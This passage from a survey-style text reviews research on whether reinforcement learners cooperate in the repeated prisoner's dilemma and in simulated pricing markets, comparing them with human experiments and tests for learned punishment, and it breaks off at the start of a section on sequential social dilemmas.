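In the following example, defection has the higher Q-value in every state, and the learners have just defected together and never explore. The learners' starting Q-values meet Bertrand and colleagues' conditions.

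| Last round | Starting value of cooperating | Starting value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 6 | 7 |
| Both cooperated | 8 | 9 |

At first the players defect in every round and each earn 2 per round. This lowers the value of defecting after mutual defection from 7 towards 5. After 17 rounds it drops below 6, the value of cooperating in that state, which has not yet been updated. The players then switch to lose-shift and cooperate after mutual defection.

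They now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Each time they defect after cooperating, they earn only 2, so the value of defecting there falls from its initial 9. Eight rounds later it drops below 8, the value of continuing to cooperate. The players then cooperate after mutual cooperation as well as after mutual defection, which completes win-stay lose-shift. From then on, the value of continued cooperation rises towards 9, so they have no reason to switch back.

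Each starting value matters at a different step. If the value of cooperating after mutual defection started below 5, the players would never stop defecting, because the value of defecting never falls below 5. If the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation started below 6.5, they could keep alternating, because the value of defecting in that state settles at 6.5. The value of cooperating after mutual cooperation must also start below 9, so that it rises once the players cooperate.

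In Bertrand and colleagues' examples, learners that broke any one of the conditions failed to reach win-stay lose-shift, but the conditions are sufficient, not necessary. The researchers suggest getting starting values by first letting the learners play at random. Here that would give 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in every state, which breaks the condition that the value of cooperating after mutual defection start below 6.5. Learners that start from these values and don't explore still reach win-stay lose-shift, in nine rounds.

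Bertrand and colleagues' second theorem adds exploration. If the learning rate and exploration rate are small enough, learners that meet the same starting conditions reach either win-stay lose-shift or lose-shift with a probability as close to 1 as desired. This takes time proportional to 1/α, during which exploration is so rare that it hardly changes the learners' path. The theorem does not establish how long they keep a cooperative policy after reaching it.

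The simulations fit this result. Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 trials of 2,000 rounds for each combination of learning rate and exploration rate. Cooperation was most likely when both rates were low, and no trial ended in cooperation when the learners took their lower-rated action 20% of the time.

### How much depends on the shared table

The proofs rely heavily on the shared table. Without exploration, two players with one table always make the same choice, so they only compare 3.6 from mutual cooperation with 2 from mutual defection. They never see one player defect alone, so their policy defects after a one-sided defection only because their initial values favored defection there. With separate tables, one learner could try cooperation before its partner did and earn 1.8 instead of 3.6.

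Bertrand and colleagues also trained a deep Q-network, first against a random partner and then against itself, with an exploration rate that fell from 50% to 1%. Over five runs, the network went from always defecting to win-stay lose-shift, which it reached after about 6,000 training iterations. Unlike in the proof, it began by cooperating after one-sided defections and returned to defecting there only at the end. These runs suggest that the result does not depend on storing Q-values in a table, but they don't show what separate learners would do, because both players used the same network.

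### When noise helps

Barfuss and Meylahn studied separate learners, beginning with an idealised case in which each learner knows the other's policy and immediately switches to the best reply. Of the 256 pairs of policies, at most four then lead to win-stay lose-shift, whatever the payoffs. Meylahn and Janssen had shown that a form of Q-learning follows the same path if the learners hold their policies fixed between updates and gather unlimited experience before each update.

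Smaller steps make cooperation much more likely. Barfuss and Meylahn kept the perfect information but had each learner move its values only part of the way at each update. They started the learners from 250 random sets of values. With a discount factor of 0.99 and both the learning rate and ε below about 0.1, up to 40–50% of the starting points led to win-stay lose-shift.

The researchers then replaced perfect information with limited samples. Each learner kept its policy fixed for a batch of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, then updated its values from the results. Chance variation in the samples made these updates noisy. More than 80% of 1,000 runs reached win-stay lose-shift, about twice the best share under perfect information. These runs used a learning rate of 0.3, which would have made cooperation less likely without the noise, so the difference in settings can't explain the improvement.

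Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that random variation pushes learners out of all three equilibria, but less easily out of win-stay lose-shift. Over time, the share of runs in always defect and grim trigger rose and then fell, while the share in win-stay lose-shift kept rising. This pattern fits their explanation, although they did not test it directly.

The noise takes time to have this effect. Learners that updated in batches needed on the order of 100,000 rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, and learners that updated after every round needed about a million. With an exploration rate of ε = 0.3, the learners cooperated little, and with ε = 0.03 they took longer to reach cooperation than at intermediate values.

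### Cooperation as a share of time

If the learning rate and exploration rate stay constant, learners never settle permanently. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) proved that with a small enough learning rate, two memory-one Q-learners keep returning to many pairs of policies, including every pair in which each policy is a best reply to some policy. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measure cooperation by the share of time that learners spend in cooperative policies, rather than by their final policies.

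To predict this share, they compare how easily learners leave two policies, win-stay lose-shift and always defect. A learner changes policy when the order of its two Q-values reverses in some state, and a reversal is most likely in the state where the values are closest. Without exploration, the smallest gap between Q-values for always defect is P − S, the payoff lost by cooperating alone. For win-stay lose-shift, it is (R + γR) − (T + γP), the payoff lost by defecting once.

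With payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0, these gaps are 1 and 3γ − 1. Win-stay lose-shift is therefore an equilibrium when γ is above one-third, but it has the larger gap only when γ is above two-thirds. Exploration raises this second boundary to

γ = 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S)])

At ε = 0.1 the boundary for these payoffs is 0.85. At ε = 0.2 it exceeds 1, so the formula predicts that defection will dominate no matter how patient the learners are, even though win-stay lose-shift can still be an equilibrium. Meylahn and Schäfer call the boundary a heuristic because it leaves out how strongly the Q-values fluctuate around each equilibrium. The boundary also doesn't depend on the learning rate.

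They tested it on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten sets of starting values for each and 200 million rounds per run. The formula predicted for each one whether the learners would mostly cooperate or mostly defect. They scored the predictions with *macro F1*, which averages accuracy over the two outcomes so that success on a common outcome doesn't obscure mistakes on a rare one. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5.

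Meylahn and Schäfer put the boundary's overall score at 0.85 to 0.95, but the score depends on what counts as cooperation:

| Learners count as cooperating if | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Cooperative policies take up more than half of the time spent in five common policy pairs | About 0.9 |
| Both defect in less than half of rounds | About 0.95 |
| Both cooperate in at least half of rounds | 0.6–0.7 |
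| Both cooperate more than half as often as a win-stay lose-shift pair would | 0.7–0.9 |

The first definition counts win-stay lose-shift, always cooperate, and lose-shift as cooperative, although two lose-shift players cooperate in only about half of rounds. Grim trigger counts as uncooperative because exploration soon ends its cooperation, but it hardly ever appeared.

Mutual cooperation scores are lower partly because one learner often cooperates while the other defects near the boundary and in the region where the formula predicts cooperation. The learners take turns defecting about equally, so neither consistently exploits the other. The boundary is therefore a good guide to when mutual defection stops dominating, but a weaker one to how often both learners cooperate.

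The main tests used learning rates and ε between 0.1 and 0.2, because starting values could still influence learners with lower rates after 200 million rounds. With both set to 0.025, the score under the first definition fell to 0.82. A constant exploration rate may eventually erase the effect of starting values, but many experiments are far too short for that.

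## How often do they cooperate, compared with people?

In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) tested Q-learners with different memories and exploration schedules. Some stored their Q-values in a table and kept a record of a fixed number of past rounds. Others used a recurrent neural network, which can in principle retain information from any earlier round.

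Every learner found the best reply to tit-for-tat, which is a fixed policy. They all had difficulty against another Q-learner, because the opponent kept changing and was not built to encourage cooperation. The learners that did best had longer histories, longer exploration schedules, and tables rather than networks, so the networks' potentially unlimited memory was no advantage.

Judging whether learners cooperate a lot or a little requires a benchmark other than the learners themselves. People provide one, because economists have run laboratory experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma since the 1970s.

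### Twelve games

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learners with people in twelve versions of the game. A player always got 50 for defecting on a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating with a defector. The versions differed in the reward for mutual cooperation, R (32, 40 or 48), and the discount factor (0.50, 0.75, 0.90 or 0.95).

The baseline learners had a memory of one round, a learning rate of 0.15 and an exploration schedule taken from research on pricing algorithms. They began by choosing at random, and their exploration rate, ε, fell below 1% after about 8,800 rounds. The researchers trained 1,000 pairs for each game. Each pair trained until neither learner's policy had changed for 100 million rounds, or until it had played a billion rounds. The researchers then froze the policies and measured cooperation over 1,000 more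 rounds.

People can't play an endless game, so each two-person match ended after a random number of rounds. With a discount factor of 0.95, a match had a 95% chance of continuing after each round and lasted 20 rounds on average. Kasberger and colleagues recruited 240 participants for the four games that combined an R of 40 or 48 with a discount factor of 0.90 or 0.95. Participants played up to 15 matches, changing partners at random within groups of ten, and could not talk to one another. Data for the other eight games came from earlier experiments.

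The table shows the share of choices that were cooperative. The last column is for learners that explored for much longer.

| R | Discount factor | People | Baseline learners | Learners with more exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 32 | 0.90 | 36% | 9% | 0% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| 40 | 0.50 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 60% | 0.4% | 0% |
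| 40 | 0.90 | 80% | 39% | 20% |
| 40 | 0.95 | 83% | 55% | 85% |
| 48 | 0.50 | 45% | 3% | 0% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 68% | 31% | 27% |
| 48 | 0.90 | 89% | 66% | 81% |
| 48 | 0.95 | 88% | 60% | 91% |

People cooperated more than the baseline learners in all twelve games, averaging 54% against 25%. The difference was statistically significant in eight games. The exceptions include the game with R = 40 and a discount factor of 0.90, despite a gap of 41 percentage points. The test compares the ranks of individual results, not their averages. Most pairs of learners in that game cooperated either nearly always or hardly ever, and those that nearly always cooperated ranked above the human groups. There were also only six human groups in that game.

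The learners in the last column tried each entry in their Q-tables about 1,000 times through random exploration alone, compared with 20 times for the baseline learners. The extra exploration raised cooperation in the three games most favourable to it and lowered it, or left it at zero, in the other nine. At a discount factor of 0.95, these learners cooperated significantly more than people when R was 40 or 48, though only by 2 and 4 points. Learners that also remembered two rounds cooperated even more, 97% and 100% of the time in those two games.

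The human figures include people's first matches, when they had little experience of the game. In their last match, people cooperated 93% of the time in both games, more than the memory-one learners' 85% and 91%. The memory-one learners' small lead therefore depends on including people's early matches, but the memory-two learners would still be ahead if only the last match were counted.

The general result holds across many settings. Kasberger and colleagues tried 75 combinations of memory length, learning rate and exploration schedule. With every combination, people's average cooperation rate over the twelve games was 20 to 50 points higher than the learners'. Starting values made a moderate difference. With R = 48 and a discount factor of 0.95, five other ways of setting them raised the baseline learners' cooperation from 60% to between 63% and 75%, still below the 88% for people.

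### Where cooperation is possible but not learned

The formulas in the previous section give the discount factor above which each cooperative policy is an equilibrium in these games:

| R | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | Impossible |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Grim trigger is an equilibrium in every game except the one with R = 32 and a discount factor of 0.50. Yet in four of the other eleven games, the baseline learners cooperated less than 3% of the time, while people cooperated 19% to 60% of the time. Win-stay lose-shift is also an equilibrium in two of those four games.

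Kasberger and colleagues mistakenly describe win-stay lose-shift as an equilibrium at R = 32 and a discount factor of 0.95. Defecting once gives payoffs of 50 and then 25, which is better than getting 32 twice. Grim trigger is therefore the only cooperative equilibrium at R = 32, and exploration soon ends the cooperation it sustains. This helps explain why more exploration cut cooperation from 38% to 8% in this game. None of the baseline learners had learned grim trigger there, so their cooperation came from policies that were not equilibria. They had stopped exploring before they could discover that defecting gave a higher payoff.

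The stability boundary that Meylahn and Schäfer derived for constant exploration does not predict these results well. At R = 40 it predicts that defection will dominate however patient the learners are. This holds at a discount factor of 0.75 but not at 0.95, where the learners with more exploration cooperated 85% of the time. Fading exploration can't fully explain the mismatch, because learners cooperated 74% of the time even when ε never fell below 5%.

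### Strategic risk

Trying to cooperate may be risky even when cooperation is an equilibrium. Economists measure this risk by assuming that the partner plays either grim trigger or always defect, then calculating how likely the partner must be to play grim trigger before a player does better with grim trigger than with always defect. The lower this probability, the safer it is to try cooperating.

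Suppose R is 40 and the discount factor is 0.75. Against a grim trigger partner, grim trigger earns a discounted total of 160 and always defect earns 125, so grim trigger gains 35. Against a partner that always defects, grim trigger earns 87 and always defect earns 100, so grim trigger loses 13. Grim trigger is therefore better if the probability that the partner plays it is above 13/48, or about 27%. This is the same calculation as for the stag hunt, with whole policies in place of single actions.

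In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues tested this measure on people by changing the number of players. If all four players must cooperate for anyone to benefit, and each of the others cooperates independently with 80% probability, the chance that all three do is 51%. A version of the measure that accounted for this predicted people's long-run cooperation better than one that ignored the number of players. In a game where long-run cooperation was below 1%, letting players exchange messages beforehand raised it to 80%, which suggests that uncertainty about the others had been the obstacle. Independent Q-learners can't exchange messages, so it is fairer to compare them with people who can't either.

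Kasberger and colleagues found that the baseline learners, like people, cooperated less in games with more strategic risk. But at the same level of risk, the two cooperated at very different rates. In the example above, with a threshold of 27%, people cooperated 60% of the time and the baseline learners almost never did.

Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proposed a related index that accounts for where the threshold lies and for how strongly the payoffs favour cooperation above it and defection below it. The index separated cooperative from uncooperative games for memory-one Q-learners better than strategic risk did. For people, the two measures disagreed about only one of 24 experimental games. Schaefer's index correctly predicted that most people would defect in that game, but one game is very little evidence.

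Schaefer also found correlations above 0.8 between people's cooperation and that of learners under similar conditions. Boczoń and colleagues report that learning algorithms of the kind used in pricing research matched people's long-run behavior in both level and pattern. Kasberger and colleagues' data support only the match in pattern. Across their twelve games, people cooperated more than twice as often as baseline learners, but the two groups' rates had a correlation of about 0.87, meaning that both tended to cooperate more in the same games.

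### How people and learners cooperate

Researchers can read a learner's policy from its Q-table, but they have to infer a person's policy from their choices. Kasberger and colleagues assumed that each person followed one of 25 policies with occasional mistakes, and estimated the mix of policies that best explained people's choices. The table shows the results at a discount factor of 0.95. The human figures for tit-for-tat and grim trigger include variants with longer memories, such as one that defects only after the partner has defected twice.

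| Policy | Learners, R = 40 | Learners, R = 48 | People, R = 40 | People, R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 23% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Always cooperate | 13% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Tit-for-tat | 19% | 6% | 83% | 44% |
| Grim trigger | 0% | 0% | 12% | 49% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 18% | 10% | Negligible | Negligible |
| Lose-shift | 9% | 64% | Negligible | Negligible |
| Other | 18% | 10% | 2% | 3% |

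Nearly all the people in these two games used a form of tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The learners' policies were more varied, and at R = 48 most of them used lose-shift. Lose-shift cooperates only after mutual defection, so a pair using it cooperates in half of rounds. It became more common when the discount factor rose from 0.90 to 0.95 at R = 48, which explains why the learners' cooperation oddly fell from 66% to 60%.

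Lose-shift is not an equilibrium. When its partner is about to cooperate, a lose-shift player could get 50 by defecting instead of 48 by cooperating, and the pair would return to mutual defection in the next round either way. Kasberger and colleagues suggest that learners don't learn to defect here because they estimate the consequences of a one-sided defection poorly.

For example, at a discount factor of 0.95, the true value of the state after a one-sided defection is about 724. But if the learner's estimate dates from when both players always defected, it will be about 500. Defecting on a cooperator then appears to be worth 525, less than the 736 for cooperating, when its true value is 738. With a learning rate of 0.15, the learner would have to visit the neglected state about 29 times to correct the estimate. The baseline schedule gives each entry in the table only about 20 random trials,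 most of them early in training, before the partner has settled on a policy.

More exploration should therefore make lose-shift less common, and it did. In the four games with the highest rewards and discount factors, win-stay lose-shift became the most common policy once each entry received 100 or more random trials. Longer memories did not make the learners more like people. With two or three rounds of memory and the baseline amount of exploration, they most often learned always-defect and versions of tit-for-tat and lose-shift, and they still hardly ever learned grim trigger.

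### Changing partners

The baseline learners stayed with one partner throughout training, while people changed partners after every match. To see whether this mattered, Kasberger and colleagues trained learners in matches of random length. When the same two learners met in every match, they cooperated about as much as the baseline learners, mainly using the lose-shift and win-stay lose-shift strategies.

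When learners changed partners within groups of ten, as people did, they cooperated less than 10% of the time in all but two games. Lose-shift disappeared, and grim trigger became the main cooperative policy. Two learners reach lose-shift when both start cooperating after mutual defection at about the same time, which is probably harder when each keeps meeting partners at different stages of learning. But groups of ten took longer to settle, so the longer training may explain some of the change.

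Making the procedure more like the human experiments widened the gap in cooperation between the learners and people. It also changed which policies the learners used, but tit-for-tat, which is common among people, remained rare. Q-learners favour win-stay lose-shift over grim trigger only when they keep the same partner.

### A few hundred rounds against 100 million

The 240 people in Kasberger and colleagues' study made 43,950 choices, about 183 each. Most pairs of learners played at least 100 million rounds before the researchers measured their cooperation. Nearly all of those rounds served only to confirm that the policies had stopped changing, but the main period of exploration still lasted thousands of rounds.

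People could also read the payoff table and had a lifetime of experience with cooperation, while the learners began with arbitrary Q-values and no knowledge of the game. With R = 40 and a discount factor of 0.95, people cooperated 69% of the time in their first match, more than the baseline learners did at the end of training. Practice in the laboratory raised this to 93% by the last match.

The experiments therefore can't show whether people cooperate more because they learn better or because they start out knowing more. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder predicted people's cooperation well with a model in which experience changes only how people begin each match, after which they respond to the previous round. Such a model can describe how people adjust during an experiment, but it doesn't explain why so many cooperate at the start.

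The experiments also don't show how a person and a Q-learner would behave together, since neither was paired with the other. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (*Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, 2024) paired people with learning algorithms online and found that people's cooperation depended on the kind of opponent. A theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted their choices better when the algorithm was a profit-maximiser.

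## Is the cooperation they learn held up by punishment?

Two memory-one learners may keep cooperating because each punishes the other's defections. They may also cooperate because they stopped exploring before they learned that defecting earns a higher reward, as the lose-shift pairs in the previous section did. Economists have tried to tell these cases apart mainly with simulated sellers that set prices by Q-learning.

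Two sellers that both keep their prices high are cooperating at the buyers' expense. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so it may not cover sellers whose algorithms learn to do this without communicating. Economists usually reserve *collusion* for high prices that sellers sustain by punishing price cuts. If the prices are high only because the algorithms learned badly, a better algorithm could undercut its rival and earn more.

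Coordination between algorithms can benefit buyers. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) simulated sellers that also bid for advertising positions. When searching took buyers a lot of effort, the Q-learners coordinated on low bids, and spending less on advertising brought prices below the competitive level. Most studies leave advertising out, so sellers can cooperate only by raising prices.

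### The standard pricing game

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, designed a game that many later studies have used. One study of language-model sellers, reviewed in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), also follows it closely. Two sellers offer similar products and choose their prices at the same moment. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first seller's sales are

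q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 1 in the denominator accounts for buyers who buy from neither seller. Each unit costs 1 to make, so the first seller's profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁. In a single round the only equilibrium is for both to charge about 1.473, the competitive price. Their combined profit is highest when both charge about 1.925, the monopoly price. With only these two prices, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

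| Profit of the seller choosing the row | Rival charges 1.925 | Rival charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.118 |
| Charge 1.473 | 0.368 | 0.223 |

The sellers in the experiment had 15 prices to choose from, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each seller's state was the pair of prices from the previous period. Each seller therefore had 225 states and 3,375 Q-values, compared with eight Q-values in the prisoner's dilemma.

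In the main experiment the learning rate was 0.15 and the discount factor 0.95. The chance of a random price in period t was e^(−0.000004t), which is 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. Each Q-value received about 20 random trials, as in Kasberger and colleagues' baseline. A session ended when neither seller's policy had changed for 100,000 periods. Sessions lasted between about 400,000 and several million periods, depending on how fast exploration faded.

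Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the *profit gain*, which is 0% if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn the monopoly profit. Over 1,000 sessions, the average was 85%. The average stayed between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning rates and exploration schedules, but fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

### A forced price cut

To find out why the sellers didn't undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. Both sellers then followed their learned policies. The rival cut its own price in the next period (from 1.78 to about 1.54, for example), and over the following periods both prices climbed back to where they had been. In more than 95% of cases the seller that made the first cut lost money overall, typically 3% to 4% of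 its discounted profit.

Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to punish. After a small forced price cut, both prices fell further before recovering, which the researchers thought would not happen if the system were just drifting back to its resting point. Punishments were also harsher at the settings where profits were higher. Sellers that could not gain from punishing priced more competitively. The profit gain fell to 16% at a discount factor of 0.35, and was small for memoryless sellers.

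Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, found similar behaviour when sellers take turns setting prices. Each seller responds to its rival's current price and doesn't need to remember its own earlier ones. With few prices to choose from, the Q-learners often reached equilibria in which they punished price cuts. With more prices, they increasingly fell into cycles in which prices fell step by step until one seller raised its price sharply. As Klein notes, these cycles keep average prices above the competitive level although they are generally not equilibria, so a high average price is poor evidence of punishment.

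### High prices without punishment

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, found high prices among sellers that gave no weight to future profits. The threat of a later price war can't deter such sellers, and Asker and colleagues traced the high prices to the update rule instead. Prices could end up close to the monopoly level when sellers updated only their profit estimate for the price they had charged, but came down to the competitive level when sellers also updated their estimates for every other price, using what each would have earned. The same change to the update rule removes spontaneous coupling in the prisoner's dilemma.

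*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reviews several related criticisms. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, who simulated a market modelled on energy trading, also attributed high prices to the way the algorithms explore. Once exploration fades, a seller can't discover that a price cut would now be profitable.

Lambin and Andréa Epivent then repeated the forced-deviation test in Calvano and colleagues' game, but forced a price increase instead of a cut. The rival responded with the same price war, even though it had gained customers from the increase. A rule of punishing every departure from the usual price would also produce this response, but people who collude are not known to behave this way.

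In *Artificial Collusion* (2026), Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel question whether the result matters in practice. They argue that Q-learners can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to be relevant to a firm. At one price change an hour, a million periods would take 114 years. The sellers must also use the same algorithm, with the same settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment. Den Boer and colleagues suggest that so much synchronisation would itself require a cartel agreement. A firm would also have little reason to stick with this algorithm, because the first alternative pricing rule they tried outperformed it.

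### Calvano and colleagues' reply

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, accepted that some high prices are *spurious*, meaning that the sellers are missing a chance to earn more. But they attributed Asker and colleagues' result to the starting Q-values. The sellers in that study began with values far above anything they could earn and always charged the price with the highest value, so they explored only by switching to another price after each disappointing result.

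Calvano and colleagues compared the two ways of exploring in a game where buyers chose the cheaper of two identical products. Each unit cost the sellers 1, and buyers would pay up to 2. Memoryless sellers that started with very high Q-values settled on prices well above cost. Those that started with neutral values and explored at random almost always settled on 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.

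With one period of memory, the randomly exploring sellers charged high prices only when they were patient. The sellers with very high starting values did so even at discount factors close to zero.

This answers part of the criticism by showing that, at least in this game, updating one price at a time does not by itself produce high prices. The effect of patience is harder to explain without punishment, but it isn't a clean test because the discount factor also changes how quickly new rewards displace old estimates, as Calvano and colleagues noted in 2020. They still count the price wars that follow price increases as genuine collusion, because grim trigger also punishes increases, but they call the behaviour puzzling.

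### Which deviations would pay

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso carried out the most thorough test so far. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the 2020 game for two million periods each, then switched off learning and exploration. The sellers then charged about 1.775 on average, two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. If both sellers charge exactly that price, the profit gain is about 87%, so the experiment reproduced the original result.

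It also reproduced the apparent punishment. After a forced one-period price cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and prices returned to their old pattern in 1,006. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, on average earning an extra 0.035 in the first period and losing 0.208 afterwards.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated each seller's most profitable policy against its frozen rival. They could do this exactly, taking all of the rival's reactions into account, because a frozen rival is a fixed environment with 225 states. Switching to this policy would have raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best reply, and only one pair had both sellers doing so.

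A single defection can lose money even when defecting for longer would make money. Suppose the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma are 5, 3, 2 and 0, and a partner answers any defection by defecting for one round and then cooperating again. A player who defects once and then cooperates gets 5 and 0, less than the 3 and 3 from steady cooperation. A player who also defects during the punishment gets 5 and 2, which is more. The forced-cut test resembles the first case, because the seller returns to its old policy after the cut. That policy may handle a price war badly, since the seller had little experience of one late in training.

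These figures are hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper. Calvano and colleagues reported there that both sellers played best replies in about half of sessions, at least in the states they visited, and that the average loss from not playing a best reply was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation considered only a single change of price, after which the seller returned to its learned policy. Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with a full best reply, so the disagreement is not entirely resolved.

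The stopping rule may explain part of the difference. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after a fixed number of periods, whereas Calvano and colleagues waited for the policies to settle. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs using Calvano and colleagues' rule, the average gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few for a precise figure, but the incentive to deviate did not disappear.

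### Why prices return

In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every one of the 225 states eventually led to the same price or the same cycle of prices. Such a pair will return to its usual prices after any disturbance, including a price increase. Calvano and colleagues had found the same in 92% of their sessions and concluded that the sellers could reliably restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue instead that the return is no evidence of punishment.

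They are right that the return alone proves little. Even pairs with random Q-tables returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, though they took 14 periods on average, compared with five for trained pairs. But a return from every state doesn't rule out punishment either. Two win-stay lose-shift players also return to mutual cooperation from all four of their states, and their one round of punishment makes defection unprofitable if they are patient enough. The profitable deviations are therefore stronger evidence against effective punishment than the shape of the return.

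Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched each seller with a scripted grim-trigger rival, which started at a cooperative price and would drop to the competitive price forever if undercut. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers undercut it, and cooperation never returned. The researchers also wrote two working punishment rules by hand that fit in the same 225-state table, so limited memory does not explain why the sellers lacked one.

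A smaller game can produce a simpler and more robust policy. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) used a frozen Q-learner from a game with six prices, in which all 60 buyers choose the cheaper seller and pay at most 4. The Q-learner had learned a form of win-stay lose-shift, in which it charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 or both charged 1 in the last period, and otherwise charges 1.

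If both sellers charge 4, each earns 120 a period. A seller who undercuts to 3 earns 180 in that period but only 30 in the next, when both charge 1. That total of 210 is less than the 240 from two periods of cooperation, so a patient seller earns more by cooperating. Normann and colleagues chose one trained policy for an experiment with people, so this example shows that Q-learners can learn a punishment that works, but not how often they do.

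### When sellers change partners

A seller that had learned a general rule for cooperating should be able to use it with a new rival. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing sellers from different sessions, with exploration off but learning still on. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

Prices did not recover when learning was switched off. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso made 2,000 new pairs from sellers that had trained in separate runs. The average price was 67% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price in the original pairs, and 13% of the way in the new pairs. If both sellers charge this lower price, the profit gain is about 22%, close to the low point in the 2020 experiment.

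Coordination collapsed just as far between sellers whose original pairs had settled on the same price, so disagreement about the price level can't be the cause. The sellers differed in how they responded to other prices. One pair might return from a price war to 1.78 through a particular sequence of prices, with each seller's move depending on the other's. A seller from another run responds differently to the first of these moves, and the sequence breaks down. In this game, training produces a convention between two particular sellers that neither can use with a seller from another run.

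Such a convention can keep prices high even if neither seller in a pair would punish a price cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed an earlier re-pairing experiment by Nico Eschenbaum and colleagues, in which coordination did survive a change of partner when each seller's state held only its own last price. A seller with that state can't see its rival's price cuts, so it can't punish them.

The frozen-policy results don't change the finding that prices are high and buyers are harmed. Some deterrence also remains, since a seller that cuts its price once and then carries on as before usually loses. Breaking up a pair would lower prices for a time, but sellers that keep learning can build a new convention, as the 2020 re-pairing showed. All these figures come from one demand model with a discount factor of 0.95. With 200 prices instead of 15, and the same amount of training, prices rose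 only 23% of the way to the monopoly level.

### Deep-learning sellers

Tabular Q-learning is slow because each period changes only one of the 3,375 Q-values. A neural network can also adjust its estimates for similar prices and choose from a continuous range. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained pairs of sellers in the same market as the 2020 experiment using *soft actor-critic*, in which one network estimates the value of each price and another chooses prices. The choices stay partly random, and the method learns where to explore more.

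After 50,000 periods, far fewer than Q-learning needs, the average profit gain over 100 runs was about 30%. Individual runs ranged from 10% to 60%, and about one in ten ended above 50%. Two sellers that picked prices uniformly at random would have a profit gain of about 40%, so a typical run is weak evidence of coordination. Even 50,000 periods would take nearly six years at one price change an hour.

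Frick also froze the policies and forced one-period price cuts. At the end of training, 36% of the cuts were unprofitable, and in these cases the sellers do appear to punish. The rival answered with one period of low prices, and both sellers then raised their prices gradually. Most of these cuts remained unprofitable when Frick repeated them for five periods. In one run that Frick examined closely, the sellers returned to high prices after a small cut but moved to roughly the competitive price after a large one.

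The 36% figure is hard to interpret, however. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41% of cuts were already unprofitable, so a seller can pass this test without colluding. The profitable cuts mostly gained hundredths of a percent or less, but Frick averaged those gains over 100 periods, which makes any one-period gain look small. Frick did not calculate the soft actor-critic sellers' best long-run deviation or re-pair sellers from different runs, which are the two tests that the Q-learners failed.

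High prices can also appear much sooner without any punishment. Frick reports that sellers trained with PPO reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods. They charged high prices whatever their rival did, so a rival could have undercut them without setting off a price war.

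## What happens when cooperation takes many steps in a larger world?

In the games so far, a learner cooperates by making a single choice, such as C or a high price. In a larger world it may have to cross a map, find its partner and arrive at the right moment, and no single movement counts as cooperating or defecting. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) calls this kind of game a *sequential social dilemma*. Cooperation and defection are properties of whole policies in these games, and an agent has to learn how to carry out each one while it learns which earns more reward.

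The payoffs must still form a dilemma. Mutual cooperation must give a higher payoff than mutual defection (R > P), cooperating with a defector (R > S), or taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S). Agents must also have a reason to defect, which can be *greed* (T > R), *fear* (P > S) or both. The prisoner's dilemma has both, the stag hunt has only fear, and the hawk-dove game has only greed.

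### Recovering a payoff matrix

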